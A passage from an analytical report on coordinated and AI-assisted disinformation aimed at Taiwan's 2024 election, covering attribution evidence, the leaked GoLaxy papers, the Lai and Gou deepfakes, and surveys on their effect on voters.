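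Coordinated activity was much more concentrated than the average suggests. Coordinated accounts wrote 20.92 percent of the comments on President Tsai's Facebook page, 7.04 percent on Lai's, 2.85 percent on Ko's and 1.76 percent on Hou's. Two groups, with 609 accounts between them, produced 81 percent of the coordinated comments on Tsai's page, or about one in six of all comments there. Those comments would have given readers of her page a false idea of how many people were angry with her, though people who read about the election elsewhere might hardly have come across these accounts.

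### From coordination to attribution

The two groups on Tsai's page wrote in ways that resembled Chinese state media, with similarity scores of 42.6 and 37.2 percent. These scores are hard to interpret without one for ordinary opposition voters, because the DPP's opponents in Taiwan also complained about the economy, egg shortages and corruption, and Chinese state media picked up many of their complaints.

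At least one story that the accounts spread began in Taiwan. On 2 January, KMT legislators held a press conference about DPP members who owned shares in Medigen, a Taiwanese vaccine maker. Coordinated accounts on PTT took up the story, and Chinese state media followed on 3 January. The later overlap with state media coverage therefore cannot show that Beijing directed the accounts.

The groups also disagreed with one another, as a selection from the institute's report makes clear:

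| Group | Accounts | What it mostly posted |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook #61009 | 439 | Attacks on Lai and the DPP over war, vaccines and corruption |
| Facebook #61019 | 170 | Attacks on the DPP, some on the KMT, some praise for the "Taiwan team" |
| Facebook #61007 | 575 | Links to material critical of the Chinese Communist Party |
| Facebook #61352 | 30 | Criticism of Israel and the United States |
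| TikTok #74001 | 55 | Laughing emojis and calls to vote for Ko |
| TikTok #74034 | 3 | Encouragement for Ko |

Group #61007 shared more links than any other, 242 posts and videos from September to December, or 22 percent of all coordinated sharing. Its campaign was against China's ruling party, so Beijing is very unlikely to have paid for it. After the defence ministry sent phones across the island an alert about a Chinese satellite launch on 9 January, other fake accounts posted in social media groups to promote the Taiwanese government and the DPP.

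Group #61019 is even odder, because nearly a quarter of its comments that week called for the DPP's removal, while 7.4 percent told people to choose the right person, walk the right path and support the "Taiwan team", which was close to Lai's campaign slogan. One operator may have posted on both sides to stir up hostility. The institute leans towards that kind of explanation and interprets attacks on both main parties as an attempt to divide society. But this theory is very hard to refute if attacks on any party count as serving Beijing. Alternatively, the software may have grouped unrelated people who often comment on the same pages.

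The same doubt applies to the smallest group, three TikTok accounts that wrote cheerful messages to Ko, mostly around noon on weekdays. Three of his supporters posting on their lunch breaks would produce the same pattern.

Taiwan AI Labs still found behaviour that deserves suspicion, and some of the coordinated accounts may have been Chinese. The striking figures for Tsai's page are evidence of how much coordinated commenting there was, but they do not measure Chinese interference.

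### Forged documents and a paternity test

ASPI identified a second set of accounts that it considers more sophisticated than Spamouflage. On 17 December an anonymous user of BreachForums, a site where criminals trade stolen data, posted what purported to be leaked Taiwanese government documents. According to one, military intelligence was funding a podcast as part of a media war against the mainland. HK01, a Hong Kong news site, reported on similar documents on 4 January after someone apparently emailed them to the newsroom.

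Three days later another BreachForums user uploaded a DNA test that supposedly proved Lai had an illegitimate child. Radio Free Asia's fact-checkers judged it a probable forgery, and ASPI agreed, because the numbers did not line up in their columns and the box for the laboratory's conclusion was empty. Fake accounts mentioned the "illegitimate son" nearly 20,000 times, including over 13,000 times on 12 January, the day before the vote. The *China Times*, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported the allegation at about the same time.

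The accounts' earlier activity links them to China. They had also shared the supposed government leak. Almost all of those on X had retweeted one account that Meta identified in 2023 as part of a China-based network. Like that network, they posed as Indians and attacked the Indian government, especially over the state of Manipur. One had posted in Chinese only about Lai's DNA test.

That combination is unusual enough to make a common operator plausible. Still, a shared retweet is weaker evidence than a shared login or payment would be, and Meta placed the network in China but did not show who ran it. ASPI also mentions a Taiwanese intelligence memo about a December 2023 meeting at which senior Chinese officials coordinated their operations against the election. The memo is not public, but if it were, it might provide stronger evidence than the retweets.

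### Terry Gou's voice, and how much of the activity used AI

Terry Gou, founder of the electronics maker Foxconn, ran for president as an independent until he withdrew in November. On polling day, Spamouflage accounts posted audio clips in which a voice like his endorsed one of the remaining candidates, according to Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* (2024). Gou had endorsed nobody. A forged letter with the same message had circulated some days earlier, and fact-checkers and Gou's campaign had rejected it. YouTube acted on the clips before many people had heard them.

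Microsoft calls the voice likely AI-generated "as Gou made no such statement". This shows that the recording was fabricated, but an impersonator could have made it without AI. Microsoft may well have better grounds that it did not publish. It also gives little of its evidence for attributing the clips to Spamouflage.

In December the network also promoted a series of AI-generated images accusing Lai of embezzlement, with a daily countdown to the DPP's removal from power. The captions were in simplified characters, although Taiwanese readers use traditional ones. Microsoft concluded that Spamouflage had amplified several pieces of AI content about the election and had created the content itself in at least two campaigns. It was the first time the company had seen a state actor use such content to try to influence a foreign election.

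Most of the traced activity probably needed no AI. Taiwan AI Labs gives no overall figure for AI use, but the comments it describes are largely slogans, insults and rows of emojis. Suspected AI videos made up only 3.5 percent of the videos that coordinated Facebook groups shared most, according to Hung and colleagues. The forged documents and the DNA test could have been made with a word processor. A language model could have written some of the comments without anyone noticing, and no study seems to have tested for this. AI clearly made it easy to turn one e-book into videos in several languages within days, but people still had to obtain the accounts that spread them.

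### The GoLaxy documents

Until August 2025, almost all the public evidence about the accounts came from outside the operations. That month, The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) described leaked papers from GoLaxy, a Beijing data company founded by the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University had obtained 399 pages, apparently from a disgruntled employee.

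The papers show that GoLaxy followed the campaign closely. A weekly report on Taiwanese opinion covered 634,448 posts and replies from 25 November to 1 December 2023. According to the Taipei Times's account of Doublethink Lab's analysis, the report compared the three parties' messages, noted when media attention to candidates jumped, and assessed how attacks on the KMT and TPP vice-presidential candidates affected voters. The New York Times found that in December GoLaxy also recommended messages that it or others could use to exploit divisions in Taiwan.

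It is not known whether anyone posted those messages. GoLaxy had a system called GoPro that was meant to write propaganda and distribute it through fake accounts, but the newspaper could not tell from the documents whether the company had used it for this purpose. In a script for a presentation to the Academy's leaders, GoLaxy's developers claimed to have hundreds of humanlike bot accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram. They were asking for more support at the time, so they had reason to exaggerate, but they also admitted that they had taken only the first step and could not yet fully serve the state's needs. Hong Kong's 2020 security law is recent news in the script, so the script probably dates from about three years before the election.

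Readers of the documents disagree about how far GoLaxy had got with its AI personas. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Goldstein and Benson believe that the personas were already in use in Taiwan. Doublethink Lab's researchers identified four accounts that they were confident belonged to GoLaxy, partly because company engineers followed or had befriended two of them, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). Ohlberg (2026) writes in *Outsourcing Influence* that the accounts found so far are at an early stage and that fully autonomous systems still seem to be mostly in testing. The more cautious reading fits the evidence better. Nothing published from the papers connects GoLaxy with the "Secret History", the mistress video or the Gou audio.

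The Online Citizen reports that GoLaxy's client list includes Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office and the military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan. GoLaxy told the New York Times that it had built no bot network, had done no work related to elections and had no affiliation with any government body. But corporate records reviewed for The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) show that government entities own almost a third of the company. After the New York Times asked for comment, GoLaxy began removing references to its national security work from its website.

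Ferenczy and Lau quote Beijing's response to the election, which was that the result "will not change the basic fact that Taiwan is part of China". This statement does not address the accusations of interference.

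## What surveys and the vote show about the effect on voters

Nobody seems to have measured how many votes AI-made material changed in January 2024. Researchers have asked voters what they believed, counted rumours, and compared opinions of Lai before and after a deepfake of him spread. They found many voters who believed claims that Beijing promotes, but little sign that deepfakes changed public opinion as a whole.

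### Whether Lai's victory means the campaign failed

On 18 January, five days after the vote, ASPI judged that the Chinese operations had probably had minimal impact on the result. It gave most of the credit to civil society and some to the government, which had warned the public about interference and cracked down on fake opinion polls. But it said the effect was hard to assess and that voters' opinions needed more research. It thought Chinese amplification of attacks on the DPP might have helped deprive the party of its legislative majority, though discontent over domestic policy and living costs was the more likely cause.

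Lai's victory is weak evidence about how the operations affected voters, because nobody knows how he would have done without them. He won by more than six percentage points, so the operations could have reduced his vote share by two points without changing who became president. To make Hou president, they would have had to move about one voter in thirty directly from Lai to Hou. A much smaller shift could have decided a close legislative seat, and the DPP fell only six seats short of a majority.

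Tim Niven, research lead at Doublethink Lab, thinks the presidential result is the wrong measure of Beijing's success. He argues in *How Taiwan Should Combat China's Information War* (2024) that Beijing also wants to make its own system attractive, convince the Taiwanese that resistance is futile and no ally will come, and wear down their trust in democracy. It has failed at the first, since fewer than one in ten Taiwanese consider China trustworthy, but he thinks it has made significant progress on the other two.

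That is a reasonable account of what Beijing wants, but it makes success harder to define, because almost any loss of trust in the government would count, including distrust the government deserved.

### What Doublethink Lab's poll found

Niven's evidence comes mainly from a telephone poll that a survey company conducted for Doublethink Lab from 1 to 10 January 2024. It reached about 1,500 adults, roughly 1,050 on landlines and 450 on mobile phones. Only 107 were in their twenties, so the pollsters counted each of these respondents about twice to match the population.

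The poll asked whether people believed claims that Doublethink Lab had seen Beijing promoting. Most KMT and TPP supporters believed the following:

- The United States is untrustworthy and wants to exploit Taiwan.
- It would definitely not send military help if China attacked.
- Taiwan's government favours certain companies and gives the public contaminated eggs and poor vaccines.
- The government is the main producer of misinformation.
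- The government is no different from the Chinese Communist Party, and Taiwan lacks freedom of speech.

Voters as a whole were satisfied with Taiwan's democracy and trusted its elections. Among TPP voters, 66 percent trusted the electoral system, but 57 percent of KMT voters distrusted it.

Some of these statements combine several claims, so someone who thought the government favoured certain companies might have agreed with the whole sentence about eggs and vaccines. The majorities among TPP supporters on the claims about the United States were slim. If about a quarter of respondents backed Ko, as voters did, the survey included some 375 of his supporters, and the margin of error for that group was at least five points either way.

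People who had switched from the DPP to another party most often cited the claim that DPP corruption had put dangerous Taiwanese-made vaccines into circulation. Niven takes this as a tangible effect of information manipulation on voting. However, the poll ended three days before the election, so the answers must refer to how people intended to vote. The poll also overlapped with the KMT's attack on the DPP over the vaccine maker Medigen, so a voter could have heard the claim without seeing anything from China.

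Belief in the vaccine story also had the strongest negative correlation with satisfaction with democracy, at -0.62 on a scale from -1 to 1. That is a strong link for a survey, but party loyalty could explain much of it. Committed opponents of the DPP are likely to believe damaging claims about its vaccines and also to be unhappy with how the country is run. A test of this explanation would check whether the link persists among supporters of the same party.

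Niven accepts that many Taiwanese spread such claims for their own reasons, but thinks Beijing probably bears significant responsibility because it has amplified them for so long. One example is the claim that the United States planned to destroy Taiwan, which Niven traces to Russian state media. A pro-China influencer in Taiwan posted it in early 2023, China's top diplomat Wang Yi raised it at a press conference, and it then reached Taiwan's mainstream news. Chinese amplification can help a story spread, but the poll did not establish where people had heard the claims they believed. LeidenAsiaCentre's *Fabricating the Facts*, based on interviews with fact-checkers, policymakers and analysts, puts more weight on Taiwan's own political and social tensions than on new technology.

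A single poll also cannot show that trust is falling. According to the news report *Survey finds 60 percent of Taiwan residents feel Chinese threat has increased*, the share of Taiwanese who considered the United States credible rose from 34 percent in 2023 to 41.2 percent in a later survey. In a May 2024 phone survey of 1,236 adults, 59.6 percent thought the United States would intervene militarily in a conflict, according to the Taipei Times (2024). These figures do not suggest that trust in the United States was falling nationally, though distrust may still have grown among KMT and TPP supporters.

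### Who was sharing rumours about the United States

*US-skepticism and transnational conspiracy in the 2024 Taiwanese presidential election* (Chang, Wang and Fang, 2024) examines how such claims circulated between 12 January and 10 November 2023. It starts with Cofacts, where users of the messaging app Line submit suspicious messages for volunteers to check. The volunteers had marked more than 41,000 messages as misinformation, and software sorted these into 34 topics by wording.

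The largest topic was relations between Taiwan, the United States and China, with 10,826 messages, compared with 2,371 attacking the DPP. Just over half of the messages about the United States portrayed it as a country in decline, too short of money or too troubled at home to keep its promises. Only about a quarter mentioned the DPP.

The researchers then searched public Facebook groups for the same headlines and links and found 4,632 posts. Many of the groups with the most posts supported KMT-leaning politicians or media, or the identity of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name. Others were devoted to Donald Trump or to conspiracy theories. On the forum PTT, the researchers found a cluster of accounts that kept commenting under the same posts and whose activity jumped at 10 a.m., as if a work shift had begun.

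If the rumours mostly reached people who already disliked the DPP, they could not have lost Lai many votes. They could still have hardened opinions or kept wavering opposition supporters from switching. But even in the Facebook group with the most matches, the researchers found only 77 in ten months, fewer than two a week, though private chats may have carried far more.

Chang and colleagues did not survey voters, so their study describes what people could have seen but can't show whether they believed it. People send Cofacts messages they already doubt, which makes it a poor guide to the rumours they accept without question. The data also end before the appearance of the doctored video of Lai praising his rivals, the "Secret History" and most of the campaign's other AI-made material.

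### How opinions of Lai changed after 9 January

In the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *AI-Generated Disinformation in the 2024 Taiwan Presidential Election* (2025), Austin Wang, who also co-wrote the rumour study, comes closest to measuring the effect of a single deepfake. The deepfake was one of Lai's campaign videos, altered with a synthetic voice and lip movements so that he seemed to admit to having an illegitimate child. On 9 January, accounts on X, Facebook and TikTok posted it at the same time, and hundreds of Facebook accounts and groups shared it.

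Wang found that public interest in the rumour jumped, drawing attention away from Lai's policies. The video had no significant effect on public opinion as a whole, but supporters of the other candidates rated Lai lower after 9 January than before. Most of them were presumably not going to vote for him, so he probably lost few votes, although the change may have put off some who were considering a late switch.

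Comparing dates cannot isolate the deepfake's effect, because other events that week could also explain the lower ratings. The forged DNA test was already circulating, and Hung and colleagues report that mainstream media took up the story of the illegitimate child on 9 and 10 January. The defence ministry also sent out its satellite alert on 9 January.

Better data on individual voters would help show whether deepfakes changed their opinions. Taiwan's main academic election survey, TEDS, interviewed 3,047 people between 22 December and 12 January, 549 of them on or after 9 January, and asked them to rate each candidate from 0 to 10. Those ratings are enough to follow opinion almost day by day. But the interviewers asked which social media people used, not whether they had seen a particular video. They interviewed 1,520 of the same people after the election but did not ask them to rate the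 candidates again.

The rumours about Lai reached people. Brookings' *What lessons can Taiwan share with the world on election interference?* (2024) cites a ranking from the Taiwan Information Environment Research Center (IORG) of the rumours people checked most on Cofacts shortly before the vote. Lai's supposed illegitimate son and corruption allegations against him were two of the top five. People who look up a rumour have heard it but not simply accepted it, so a high ranking may reflect suspicion as much as belief. The ranking also covers rumours in every form, including plain text.

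Brookings says there is strong evidence that Chinese interference may affect TikTok users more than others. In IORG's surveys of February and October 2023, these users were more inclined than non-users to believe pro-China claims. TikTok may have changed their views, but people who already had friendlier views of China may also be more willing to use a Chinese-owned app. Researchers would have to follow people from before they joined TikTok to separate these two explanations.

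### What it would take to isolate the effect of AI

In a 2024 survey taken after the election and described in the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Truth Matters*, 95 percent of respondents said they had received misinformation, up from 83 percent a year earlier. People can report only the misinformation they recognised, so someone completely fooled by a deepfake would not report it.

Sung (2026), in *Taiwan's 2025 misinformation survey*, reports that over 70 percent of 2,755 respondents in October 2025 were confident they could identify false content made with AI. Nearly 64 percent relied mainly on their own knowledge and experience to judge information. Sung warns that this confidence may not match people's real ability. The respondents belonged to a university's online survey panel, so they were probably more comfortable using the internet than the average voter.

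An experiment could measure the effect of a deepfake directly. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes one from 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The researchers randomly assigned people to watch a genuine political speech or an altered one, so other news could not explain a difference between the groups. They questioned the participants again over the following days. The deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised the videos were fake.

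There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on Taiwanese voters and the 2024 deepfakes. A good one would show the altered Lai video to some people, give others the same allegation as plain text, and show the rest neither. Comparing the readers with the people who saw neither would measure the effect of the rumour, and comparing the viewers with the readers would measure the effect of using AI. Without the text group, researchers could blame AI for damage that the allegation would have done as plain text.

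Even then, the researchers would need the platforms' records of who watched the video during the campaign to estimate its effect on the election. An experiment would also need about 37,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in Lai's support from 40 to 39 percent. Ratings of a candidate are easier to study because they can shift without anyone changing their vote, but for the same reason they are weaker evidence of an effect on the result.

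### Whether Taiwan's defences worked

Many accounts of the election credit Taiwan's response with limiting the damage. Ferenczy and Lau write that Taiwan countered Chinese interference "to a great extent", though they also point to weaknesses such as poorly regulated subsidised trips to China and opaque funding of temples. *Stronger Together*, from the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation, says that coalitions like the one in Taiwan have strengthened society in "tangible and practical ways". It relies on the experience of Doublethink Lab, where Lau works, and the lab's partners. These people know the work well, but they are also judging their own success.

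In 2022, the Taiwan FactCheck Center published a guide to recurring election rumours so that voters could recognise them when they came back. Before the 2024 vote, it also drew up a list of experts to consult on AI fakes. According to Brookings, a government task force aimed to rebut false claims within four hours of spotting them.

Newsrooms were less consistent. Hung and colleagues interviewed managers at five news organisations. Public television used only material from the candidates, their campaign offices and their official pages. Radio Taiwan International checked suspicious items with fact-checkers and government agencies. The Central News Agency waited for fact-checkers' findings and held back scandal videos it could not verify, but might report on them if a legislator or a major party brought them up.

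FTV, a commercial broadcaster, did not work with the Taiwan FactCheck Center, and thought that by the time traditional media could correct a falsehood, social media had already shaped opinion. TVBS, another commercial broadcaster, had been careful with the fake Ko recording but published fabricated polls on its website, even though its own polling centre had immediately told managers that the source was fake.

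Sung reports that 79 percent of respondents knew of fact-checking organisations in 2025, up from 59 percent in 2023, and that 67 percent had used their services. These figures are encouraging, but they do not measure how many people changed their minds after a correction. Government rebuttals also face distrust, since most KMT and TPP supporters in Doublethink Lab's poll saw the government as the main source of misinformation.

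Accounts differ on how much the rumours of vote-rigging influenced voters. 李 (2024) says in *剖析2024年台灣總統大選選舉作票不實訊息* that the rumours soon died down because the counting was transparent and civil society, the government and most media responded quickly. Niven says that many TPP voters took them seriously, and that the pre-election figure of 66 percent who trusted the system is probably out of date. Neither has polls from before and after the vote to prove it. Hou and Ko also conceded as soon as the count was over, which may have calmed their supporters more than any fact-check did.

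For *Understanding Voter Fraud Misinformation Videos during the 2024 Taiwan Election on YouTube* (2025), Li, Wang and Wang of Renmin University of China in Beijing examined 5,641 videos from the three weeks around and after the vote. DPP-aligned channels made the most videos about claims of voter fraud, generally to refute them. Videos about these claims drew more comments but fewer likes than other videos. The researchers did not measure whether the refutations convinced anyone who had believed the claims.

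The attack may also have failed for reasons that had little to do with the defenders, such as the operators' use of simplified characters or YouTube's quick suspension of channels. To measure what the advance warnings added, researchers could have sent them to a random half of a survey panel before the campaign and later asked both halves which rumours they had heard and believed. They would also have had to ask what people thought of the candidates, since someone who recognises a deepfake may still think less of the candidate it targets.
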